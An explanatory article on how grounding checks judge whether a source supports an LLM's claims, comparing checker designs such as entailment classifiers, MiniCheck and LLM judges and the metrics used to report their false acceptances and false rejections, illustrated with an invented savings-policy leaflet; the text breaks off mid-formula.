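# Evaluating grounding checks for LLM outputs: false positives and false negatives on paraphrases, numbers and guarantees

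## What does a grounding check decide, and what are its two kinds of error?

A grounding check takes a source text and a statement written by a language model and decides whether the source supports the statement. Researchers also call it a faithfulness, groundedness or attribution check. Developers use these checks because language models produce fluent sentences that their sources do not support, called hallucinations. Models do this even in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. The checker may be a small trained classifier or a large general model with a prompt. Either way, it accepts or flags the statement, so it can err by accepting a statement that the source does not support or by flagging one that it does.

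Take as the source an invented leaflet for a savings policy, which reads in full:

> The policy earns a guaranteed rate of 1.5% a year. The illustrated rate is 4.2% a year, which includes bonuses that are not guaranteed. A charge of 3% of the policy's value applies on surrender before year 5.

Surrendering a policy means cashing it in early. An illustrated rate is the provider's projection of what the policy might earn.

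### Source, claim and support

The source is the text or table that a claim is checked against, here the leaflet. A claim is a single statement, usually a sentence or part of one. A claim is supported if everything in it follows from the source, and unsupported otherwise.

The word "everything" makes the standard strict. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, gives the example of a sentence that names Google's two founders correctly but dates the founding to 1975. The whole claim fails because the date is wrong. The service treats each sentence as one claim, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, fails, although a system that split it into two claims would pass the one about Winslet. The service skips sentences that assert nothing that needs a source, such as "Here is what I found".

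A claim's meaning also depends on its context. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) use the reply "he was 25 years old" from a conversation about George Harrison. Nobody can check this reply without the earlier turns, which show it to mean that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Their test is then whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim.

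A claim "follows from" a text when the text entails it. In formal logic, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible circumstance in which the text is true. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows why this definition does not fit the everyday task. It is too narrow because "There are Algerians in Paris" does not imply "There are Algerians in France" unless we add that Paris is in France. It is also too wide because a handful of axioms logically implies theorems that no ordinary reader could derive.

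The most widely cited alternative to the logical definition comes from the researchers who set up the first entailment contests. They say a text entails a claim if a person reading the text would typically infer that the claim is most probably true. Korman and colleagues object that a reader of "John entered a million-ticket raffle" will infer that John very probably lost, even though the text leaves open who won. Under their revised definition, a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is probable. By this standard, the leaflet doesn't support "The policy will earn 4.2% a year", even if a reader thinks the bonuses are very likely to arrive.

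Korman and colleagues point out that what a reader may infer depends on what that reader knows, so entailment is relative to a group. A chemist can infer the formula from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate", but most people cannot. They also note that adding text can remove an entailment. "And the tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy, but not once the next line, "But not really", is added. A grounding check therefore has to use the whole relevant text as its source. If a system cuts off the leaflet's last sentence after the word "surrender", the fragment supports the claim that a charge applies at any time, but the full sentence does not.

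Definitions of grounding differ in how much inference they allow. Rashkin and colleagues accept arithmetic and reasoning over several steps. Harrison's age can be calculated by subtracting dates, and a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films can support a total of 558, although the reader must know that these films make up the trilogy. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers two tiers, one of them stricter. According to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, any information not stated in the source lowers the score in the "Classic" tier, even if it is a reasonable inference, while the "Standard" tier allows for reasoning. A correct calculation from the leaflet could therefore lower the score in the Classic tier but not in the Standard tier. Some apparent errors thus result from different definitions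 of grounding. The labels below follow Rashkin and colleagues and count sound inferences as supported.

### Support and truth

A grounding check decides only whether the leaflet supports a claim, so the leaflet's accuracy has to be checked separately. Suppose the company register confirms that the provider has sold savings policies since 1998, but the leaflet contains nothing about the provider's history. The claim "The provider has sold savings policies since 1998" is then true but unsupported. If the contract sets the surrender charge at 4% and the leaflet misprints it as 3%, a claim that the charge is 3% is supported but false.

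In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators read news articles alongside one-sentence summaries. One article covered the race for mayor of London without giving the year. The journalist's own summary and one of the machine-written ones both correctly placed the election in 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that is not in the document. But over 90% of the information that the summaries added from outside the article was wrong, so in that collection a lack of support was a good warning sign of falsehood.

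Whether a system should tolerate true additions depends on its use. Maynez and colleagues favour tolerating them in summaries, where background knowledge can make the text richer. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position for finance in *K-FinHallu*, a benchmark built on Korean financial documents. They argue that financial information goes out of date, so answers must come from authoritative documents rather than the model's training. Their position suits the leaflet better, because a customer who asks about this policy wants its terms, and a model's general knowledge of savings policies may apply to a different product or year.

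### Contradiction and silence

A claim can lack support because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, separates these cases with the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a similar collection that adds tables to the evidence, a supported claim needs evidence for every piece of information in it, but evidence against a single piece is enough to refute it. *FEVEROUS* found that requiring an explicit refutation gave odd labels, so it asked annotators whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence.

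Many papers use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but not always in the same sense, so "contradiction" and "silence" are clearer terms. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if it needs knowledge from outside it. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document. One of their examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article did not confirm that he was, so this is a case of silence, even though they class it as intrinsic.

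Most checks, including HalluGuard, give the same final verdict to claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't address. That is enough to decide whether to pass a claim, but anyone acting on a flag needs to know which case applies. A contradicted claim needs correcting from the source, while a claim the source doesn't address may only need a second document.

### Eight claims about the leaflet

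| Claim | Relation to the leaflet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is certain to earn at least 1.5% a year. | Faithful paraphrase | Supported |
| The policy earns a guaranteed rate of 2.5% a year. | Near-copy with one digit changed | Unsupported (contradiction) |
| The illustrated rate is 2.7 percentage points above the guaranteed rate. | Correct calculation, 4.2 − 1.5 | Supported |
| The illustrated rate is about 4% a year. | Rounded figure | Supported |
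| The policy earns a guaranteed 4.2% a year. | Correct figure, promise added | Unsupported (contradiction) |
| A charge of 3% of the policy's value applies on surrender. | Condition "before year 5" dropped | Unsupported (see below) |
| The provider has sold savings policies since 1998. | True, but absent from the leaflet | Unsupported (silence) |
| The policy earns a guaranteed 1.5% a year and has no surrender charge. | First half correct, second half wrong | Unsupported (contradiction) |

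Two of the labels need a comment. The rounded figure is supported because "about" announces the rounding; without that word, careful annotators could disagree.

The claim with the dropped condition is unsupported either way, though it is harder to classify as silence or contradiction. The leaflet doesn't explicitly mention surrender in year 5 or later, which points to silence. But most readers will take "before year 5" to mean that the charge then ends, just as a reader who learns that most passengers survived a crash concludes that some died. The *FEVEROUS* question also points to contradiction, since a customer who keeps the policy in year 8 for fear of the charge has good reason to feel misled.

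### The two errors

A check's verdict and the correct label together give four possible outcomes. The counts below come from Bergeron and colleagues' test of HalluGuard, a checking model with 4 billion parameters, on RAGTruth. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts.

| | Check accepts the claim | Check flags the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is supported** | Correct acceptance: 13,649 | False rejection: 1,396 |
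| **Claim is unsupported** | False acceptance: 282 | Correct rejection: 984 |

A false acceptance occurs when the check passes an unsupported claim, such as "guaranteed 4.2%", which then reaches a customer. A false rejection occurs when the check flags a supported claim, such as the paraphrase with "certain to earn at least 1.5%".

The usual statistical terms for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", are easy to misread in this field because their meaning depends on which class a paper counts as positive. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), which re-examines five automatic checkers, labels supported claims 1, so its false positives are unsupported claims that got through. Bergeron and colleagues treat the hallucinated label as positive, so their false positives are supported claims that the model flagged. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), on training a detector,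 also labels hallucinated claims 1.

Readers might compare the figures in *Verify with Caution* and *HalluGuard*, since both report results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that includes RAGTruth, but the two papers define a true positive differently. HalluGuard's "true positive rate" of 77.7% is the share of hallucinations it caught. Under Godbole and Jia's convention in *Verify with Caution*, the same predictions would have a true positive rate of 90.7%, the share of supported claims HalluGuard accepted.

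"False acceptance" and "false rejection" name the mistake itself and do not depend on the coding. Cho and colleagues use "False Acceptance" differently, for a language model that answers a question when its documents do not contain the answer. Here the term always means an error of the check, not of the model that writes the answer.

### What each error costs

A false acceptance harms the person who relies on the claim. A customer who puts £10,000 into the policy for ten years, believing that 4.2% is guaranteed, expects about £15,090, but the guaranteed rate yields about £11,605. A false rejection withholds or rewrites a correct answer, and when it happens often, people stop taking the flags seriously. HalluGuard flagged 2,380 claims on RAGTruth, and more than half of them were supported. Godbole and Jia note that the relative harm of the two errors depends on the user.

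A false rejection can do more than waste a reader's time when a system acts on its flags. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits a model's answer into claims, checks each against European heart guidelines and rewrites the ones it flags. The researchers checked by hand all 606 claims flagged in the first pass. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and 87 involved other sources or other versions of a guideline. The rewriting step introduced 35% of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers, so an unnecessary flag can lead the pipeline to put an error into a correct sentence. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found few hallucinations that the checker had missed, an estimated 3.2% of accepted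 claims. Even a few matter in medicine, because one wrong threshold or drug class can change a treatment.

### Where the checks run

A grounding check can filter a model's answers. Google Cloud designed its service to respond in under half a second so that a chatbot can screen each answer before showing it. A check can also produce scores for ranking models. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), three language models judged answers to 1,719 requests. They first disqualified any answer that did not properly address the request, then checked whether the supplied document fully supported each remaining answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the requests and updates the judges. Finally, a check can supply a reward during training. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), an entailed claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each weighted by the checker's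 confidence. If the checker calls almost every claim neutral, the model learns nothing from that part of the reward.

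## How do grounding checks reach a verdict?

Most grounding checks score a claim and accept it if the score is above a threshold. The score may be the number of words the claim shares with the source, or a classifier's estimate of the probability that the source entails the claim. Other checks ask a general language model for a verdict directly. Many of a check's errors can be predicted from which of these methods it uses.

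### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The simplest checks count matching words. One common measure, ROUGE-2 precision, is the share of the claim's bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) that also occur in the source. The savings leaflet guarantees 1.5% a year. The false claim "The policy earns a guaranteed rate of 2.5% a year" has nine bigrams, and seven occur in the leaflet, so it scores 0.78. The faithful paraphrase "The policy is certain to earn at least 1.5% a year" shares only three of its ten bigrams and scores 0.30. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the false claim.

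Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A model turns the source and the claim into vectors (lists of numbers), and the check measures the distance between them. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. This helps with paraphrases, since "certain" and "guaranteed" get similar vectors, but "1.5%" and "2.5%" do too. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) points out that such measures miss small wording changes that alter the facts but leave the similarity high.

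### Entailment classifiers and long sources

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In a grounding check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials this way. It paired each sentence of a summary with the trial record, counted the sentence as supported if its entailment probability was above 0.5, and used the share of supported sentences as the summary's score.

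Many classifiers accept only a few hundred words at a time, so a long source has to go in piece by piece. The check cuts the document d into k chunks, d₁ to dₖ, scores the claim c against each chunk, and keeps the highest score:

A(d, c) = max [ A(d₁, c), A(d₂, c), …, A(dₖ, c) ]

This works only if a single chunk contains all the evidence. Suppose the leaflet is split after its first sentence. The claim "The illustrated rate is 2.7 percentage points above the guaranteed rate" is correct, but the first chunk has only the 1.5% and the second only the 4.2%. Neither chunk supports the claim on its own, so both scores are low and the check rejects it. In principle the formula can also cause false acceptances, because one mistakenly high score among many chunks is enough for the claim to pass.

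Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents split into chunks of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). On documents long enough to need splitting, the chunked version accepted claims 6% less often on average. It caught more of the unsupported claims but also rejected more of the supported ones.

Godbole and Jia identified claims with spread-out evidence by picking those that shared more bigrams with the whole document than with any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from "supported" to "unsupported". Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%, so the extra false acceptances that the formula allows were rare. When a single chunk shared as many bigrams with the claim as the whole document did, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets. The bigram test probably misses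 some claims with spread-out evidence, since a claim can draw on two distant passages without reusing the words of either.

### MiniCheck and small trained verifiers

Sentences often contain several facts, which also makes them hard to check, because a classifier may give a sentence a high score when most of its facts are right. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a model-written summary of a television interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, since it attributes a view on weather and a view on labour to each side. In the interview, however, the expert accepts weather as an excuse and objects only to labour problems. To catch the error, a checker has to separate the four facts and combine remarks from different parts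 of the conversation.

Entailment datasets at the time had few examples like this, so Tang and colleagues used language models to make them. Their first method, claim-to-document, starts from a claim written by a person and builds documents around it. Here it is with an invented claim, "The policy guarantees 1.5% a year and charges 3% on early surrender":

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, the smallest statements that a checker can verify separately. This claim has two, the guarantee and the charge.
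2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For the guarantee, these could be "The policy belongs to Class B" and "Class B policies guarantee 1.5% a year".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. If the Class B sentence is missing, the document still mentions a guarantee of 1.5%, but nothing connects it to this policy. A further GPT-4 check removes cases where the remaining sentence and the other facts are enough to support the claim anyway.
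5. The pipeline merges every possible subset of the facts into a smaller claim and labels each one against each document. The document without the Class B sentence still supports the smaller claim about the surrender charge.

The resulting examples are hard to fit by matching words. The same claim appears with both labels, paired with documents that differ mainly by one missing sentence, and the same document supports one claim but not a slightly longer one. To label all of these correctly, a model has to look for evidence for every fact in the claim and combine sentences to find it.

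Documents made this way can be artificial, so the second method, document-to-claim, starts from documents that people wrote. It cuts a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. Tang and colleagues assumed these summaries were faithful because the parts were short. The pipeline then deletes one sentence at a time from a part, and GPT-4 decides which atomic facts of the summary the shortened text still supports. A claim that merges several facts gets the label "supported" only if the text supports all of them. Finally, GPT-4 checks each summary's facts against the other two parts of the document, which may give the same information in different words.

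The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, and trained Flan-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which then combined ten datasets of claims with human labels. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

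MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%, but checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%. The training data seems to explain most of MiniCheck's advantage, because the same Flan-T5 model scored only 61.4% when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples. GPT-4 supplied most of the training labels, so MiniCheck can learn GPT-4's mistakes. It also returns a score without an explanation.

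A later 7-billion-parameter version, which Godbole and Jia tested with chunks, raised the score to 77.4%, but it can still fail on simple reasoning. In a test from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), it rejected the claim that water boils at 100C when the source gave the boiling point as 212F. A 1-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict accepted the claim, although its reasoning included the statement that 100C equals 100F.

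Written reasoning can make small verifiers much more accurate. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a verifier with 1 billion parameters scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact when it wrote a short rationale before the verdict, and 57.5% without one. But reasoning does not remove the familiar errors. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the mistakes of their own small verifier on LLM-AggreFact. Its most common mistake was accepting a claim because the wording resembled the source, followed by failing to combine evidence from several sentences. On scientific claims, its most common mistake was rejecting a claim because the source didn't spell out every part of it.

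### Detectors that mark unsupported spans

Span detectors mark which words in an answer are unsupported, which a verdict on a whole sentence does not show. Some use a tagger that labels each token as supported or unsupported and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a span. Others use a language model to quote the unsupported passages, and a program then finds each quotation in the answer.

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on documents, source code and the output of software tools. Slightly under half of the training data was new, and the rest came from existing collections, including RAGTruth. To make the new examples, the researchers took correct answers, had a model put small errors into about half of them, and recorded which characters had changed. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only the invented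 name `set_active_device` counts as unsupported.

The detectors were scored by span-F1, which combines precision (the share of marked characters that are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported characters that the detector marked). A perfect detector scores 1. The quoting model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.689 overall and 0.602 on code. The tagger, with 307 million parameters, scored 0.642 overall and 0.508 on code. General language models given only a prompt scored at most 0.22 on code.

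Part of that last gap probably exists because the detectors were trained on thousands of errors made by the same procedure as those in the test. On RAGTruth, whose answers contain real model errors, the quoting model's span-F1 was 0.574.

The other checkers failed on code. MiniCheck-7B flagged every answer that contained an error, but only half of the answers it flagged contained one. About half of the test answers were faulty, so flagging every answer would have worked equally well. New code does not appear in the old code that serves as the source. Kovács and colleagues observed that most of these checkers flagged correct new lines as unsupported, when they should have tested whether the change followed from the developer's request and the existing code.

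Omissions are harder for any detector that marks words. When a claim about the surrender charge drops the condition "before year 5", every remaining phrase still comes from the leaflet, so the detector has no obvious span to mark.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that needs no extra training. A developer prompts it with the source, the claim and instructions, and it returns a verdict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage word for word. If the quotation is exact, a reviewer can see which passage the judge marked as unsupported, but Kovács and colleagues found that a judge's quotations sometimes did not match the answer's text.

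The wording of the prompt affects which errors a judge makes. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails it, and adds, "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". This instruction reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A judge that follows it closely might reject even the correct subtraction of 1.5 from 4.2.

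Ye and colleagues give the judge a procedure instead. They treat each claim as a true/false question in a reading test and tell the model to work through four criteria in order:

1. The source mentions the subject and the object of the claim.
2. The source supports how the claim describes them.
3. The source supports the relation between them.
4. Anything still unverified can be inferred from the source.

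The model rejects a claim that fails the first criterion. At the second and third, it rejects a claim only if the source conflicts with it, and otherwise leaves the open point for the fourth and last criterion. In the paper's example, the source explains that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa". It never directly mentions the claim "Vapour can change into ice", so a check limited to explicit statements would reject it. Under the fourth criterion, the model can combine the two reversed steps, vapour to water and water to ice, and accept the claim.

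Using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, this method scored 78.0% on FacTax-Benchmark, a collection of news and dialogue summaries. The best earlier method scored 75.3%. On LLM-AggreFact it scored 76.3%, below the 77.4% of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Removing both the criteria and an earlier step that splits claims into facts lowered the scores to 74.8% and 74.7%, respectively. Two rewordings of the prompt changed the results by less than 1.5 points.

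The version that reasons freely before answering scored 1.8 points lower on LLM-AggreFact than the guided version, even though it used about 5,800 tokens compared with about 1,000. Ye and colleagues also found that their judge was sometimes too strict. In one case it identified support for the fact in the source, but still rejected the fact because the wording differed slightly.

### Splitting claims and combining verdicts

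Like some other pipelines, the method of Ye and colleagues splits a claim into atomic facts, verifies each one, and accepts the claim only if every fact passes. Splitting makes a single wrong detail easier to see, but each additional fact is another chance for a false rejection. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of supported claims with four facts.

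A careless split can also create an error. The claim "A charge of 3% applies if the customer surrenders before year 5" is supported, but a pipeline might extract only "A charge of 3% applies on surrender", which omits the condition and is unsupported.

Splitting claims has a small measured benefit on LLM-AggreFact. Tang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of their best MiniCheck model by 1.4, while doubling the cost of GPT-4. Ye and colleagues also gained 0.3 points on LLM-AggreFact with their larger model. On FacTax-Benchmark, splitting added 1.8 points. Most claims in LLM-AggreFact are single sentences with few facts, so there is little to gain from splitting them.

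In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a pipeline that their company sells. It asks two fast models about each part of a claim. Unless both are confident that the source supports the claim, it also asks a slower, more capable model. A fixed rule starts from even odds, adjusts them after every answer, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

On news summaries several sentences long, the pipeline caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of the fast models, checking the whole summary in a single call, caught 21. Across the eleven datasets now in LLM-AggreFact, the pipeline rejected 77.2% of unsupported claims and the fast model 66.6%. The pipeline also wrongly rejected more supported claims, accepting 81.9% of them compared with the fast model's 89.1%. Some of the difference may come from the pipeline's extra models rather than from the splitting.

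### Rules and likelihoods

Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect. The most common kind compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Others pass calculations to a solver or look for hedge words such as "projected". A rule that requires every number in a claim to appear in the source would reject the correct difference of 2.7 percentage points and accept "The policy earns a guaranteed 4.2% a year", because 4.2% is in the leaflet.

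Hobbs and Hinson's pipeline includes a rule that compares numbers. In their test, it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were far more common, so each count was just under 0.5% of its class. The rule barely changed balanced accuracy across all the claims combined.

Another approach uses a language model's probabilities and needs no labelled training data. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) describes a method in which a model calculates how probable each sentence of an answer is with and without the source. If the source makes a sentence much more probable, the sentence probably draws on it. If the probability hardly changes, the method flags the sentence.

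Bouke reports that, on RAGTruth, its method rated a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one 71.7% to 74.5% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The method did about as well as trained checkers that read the source in chunks, but worse than an LLM judge or a trained checker that read the whole source. With the smallest model, it needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. It works worst on short questions that the model can answer from memory, because a supported sentence is then probable even without the source and can look unsupported. It could also miss an unsupported sentence that copies the source except for one digit, because the source makes all the other words more probable.

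### The leading checkers in 2026

In November 2026, the top five single models on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard were decision models, Hobbs and Hinson's term for models that answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Several companies released decision models that year. The table compares some of them with the other designs, using results from Hobbs and Hinson, *ThinknCheck*, and Ye and colleagues.

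| Checker | Design | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Pipeline of three models | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.5% |
| Clef | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.0% |
| ThinknCheck | Small verifier that writes a rationale, 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Small trained verifier, 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LLM judge with test-taking prompt, 30 billion | 76.3% |
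| GPT-4o | LLM judge with a direct prompt | 75.9% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | Small trained verifier, 770 million | 75.0% |

The top systems' scores are too close to rank. Hobbs and Hinson put the 95% interval for their own score at 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the scores of the best two decision models. They also asked the pipeline's most capable component, an unnamed general frontier model, once about each claim in a sample of 2,992. It scored 79.6% and the full pipeline 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The pipeline records which answers led to each verdict, but its extra steps have not been shown to make it more accurate than asking one strong model a plain question.

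### What two commercial services return

Google Cloud's grounding service takes an answer and up to 200 source texts. It returns a support score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer, the passages that support it, and a list that links each sentence to those passages. The score is roughly the share of claims that the sources support. When an answer names the right director of *Titanic* in one sentence and a wrong actor in the next, the score is 0.54, and the second sentence gets no citation.

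An overall score can hide an isolated error. If the score measures the share of supported claims, an answer with nine correct sentences and one invented sentence will score about 0.9. Developers can turn on an option that scores each sentence separately. They can also set a citation threshold, which is 0.6 by default. A higher threshold produces fewer but better-supported citations.

The contextual grounding check in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for building applications on language models, gives each response two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response answers the user's question. In one of Amazon's examples, a bank's fee list sets the charge for late credit card payments at 23.99%. An answer that calls this the card's transaction charge is relevant but ungrounded. If the customer asked about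 a current account, an answer that correctly reports the late-payment charge is grounded but irrelevant.

The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and chooses whether the service blocks responses that fall below it or only reports them. For conversational uses and answers that involve reasoning, Amazon suggests starting with a minimum of 0.7 and the Standard tier, which allows for inference. The default is the stricter Classic tier. The same response can score differently in the two tiers, so Amazon advises developers to retest their minimums before switching.

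## How should the two error rates be measured and reported?

To measure a check's errors, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled and compare its verdicts with the labels. Each error rate has its own denominator:

a = unsupported claims accepted ÷ all unsupported claims (the false acceptance rate)

r = supported claims flagged ÷ all supported claims (the false rejection rate)

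Suppose a check with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% is applied to 1,000 claims, 5% of which are unsupported.

| | Check accepts | Check flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| **Unsupported** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Only about 30% of the flags point to a real problem, even though the check correctly passes 90% of the supported claims. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate on them produces 95 false flags per 1,000 claims, compared with 40 correct flags. Counting every flagged claim as unsupported would give a rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

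Many common measures depend on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are unsupported. The next table shows this for the same check on 1,000 claims at base rates of 5% and 50%.

| Measure | Formula | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (a + r) ÷ 2 | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all claims | 89.5% | 85% |
| Precision of a flag | unsupported claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged | 30% | 89% |
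| F1, unsupported class | 2 × precision × (1 − a) ÷ (precision + 1 − a) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| F1, supported class | the same formula with the classes swapped | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.39 | 0.70 |

### What each measure hides

Accuracy can be high even when a check fails on the rarer class. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a check that accepts everything is 95% accurate, and so more accurate than the check in the example. Kappa is meant to correct for this by subtracting the agreement two raters would reach by chance, but it also falls when one class is rare.

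Precision matters to whoever reads the flags, but precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. Half the test answers in the Korean finance benchmark of Cho and colleagues are hallucinated. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged, 88% were hallucinated, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of the faithful answers. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 28% if only 5% of answers were hallucinated.

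F1 combines precision with the share of unsupported claims that the check catches, and it leaves out correct acceptances. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 88% of the faithful answers and Qwen3-8B about 9%, yet Llama has the slightly higher F1, 0.674 against 0.655. A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.667, which is also higher than Qwen's score. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, so the example check can score 0.43 or 0.94 on the same verdicts.

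The area under the ROC curve (AUC) applies to checks that return a score. The curve plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the share of supported claims flagged, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that Bouke reported for the likelihood method:

AUC = P(score of an unsupported claim < score of a supported claim), with ties counting half

Because it covers all thresholds, it hides how the check behaves at the one in use. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested several checks on 208 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels. Three of them had almost the same AUC, but very different errors at their usual settings:

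| Check | AUC | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.88 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.90 | 3% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate or on which class counts as positive. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing a judge that will compare language models. Their argument uses Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. On average, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If the models truly differ by 10 percentage points in how often they make unsupported claims, a check with a J of 0.7 will measure an average difference of 7 points.

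One of their examples has 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A is better for measuring how often models break the policy. For someone who has to read the alarms, A's 16 extra catches may not be worth the 64 extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, and few users would want exactly that balance.

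### Equal scores can come from different errors

Godbole and Jia found this problem throughout LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which most of the leading checkers have published results. On its ExpertQA portion, which contains answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo has a balanced accuracy of 60.8% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has 60.0%, but their error rates are nearly reversed. GPT-4-turbo accepts 47% of the unsupported claims and rejects 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepts 33% of the unsupported claims and rejects 47% of the supported ones.

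Neither check is consistently lenient or strict across datasets. On news summaries from AggreFact-CNN, GPT-4-turbo accepts 71% of the unsupported claims and rejects only 2% of the supported ones. On FactCheck-GPT, it accepts 15% of the unsupported claims and rejects 26% of the supported ones. Each check's accuracy on supported claims differs from its accuracy on unsupported claims by more than 20 percentage points on 7 of the 14 datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a check that is lenient on one kind of text will be lenient on another.

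The two checks also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both checks flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9, and it was lower where unsupported claims were rare. Two teams could therefore test the same language model with equally ranked checks and get largely different lists of errors.

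### From the flagged share to the true rate

Researchers often run a check to estimate how many of a model's claims are unsupported. The share of claims that the check flags, f, mixes correct flags with false ones. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, then:

f = u(1 − a) + (1 − u)r

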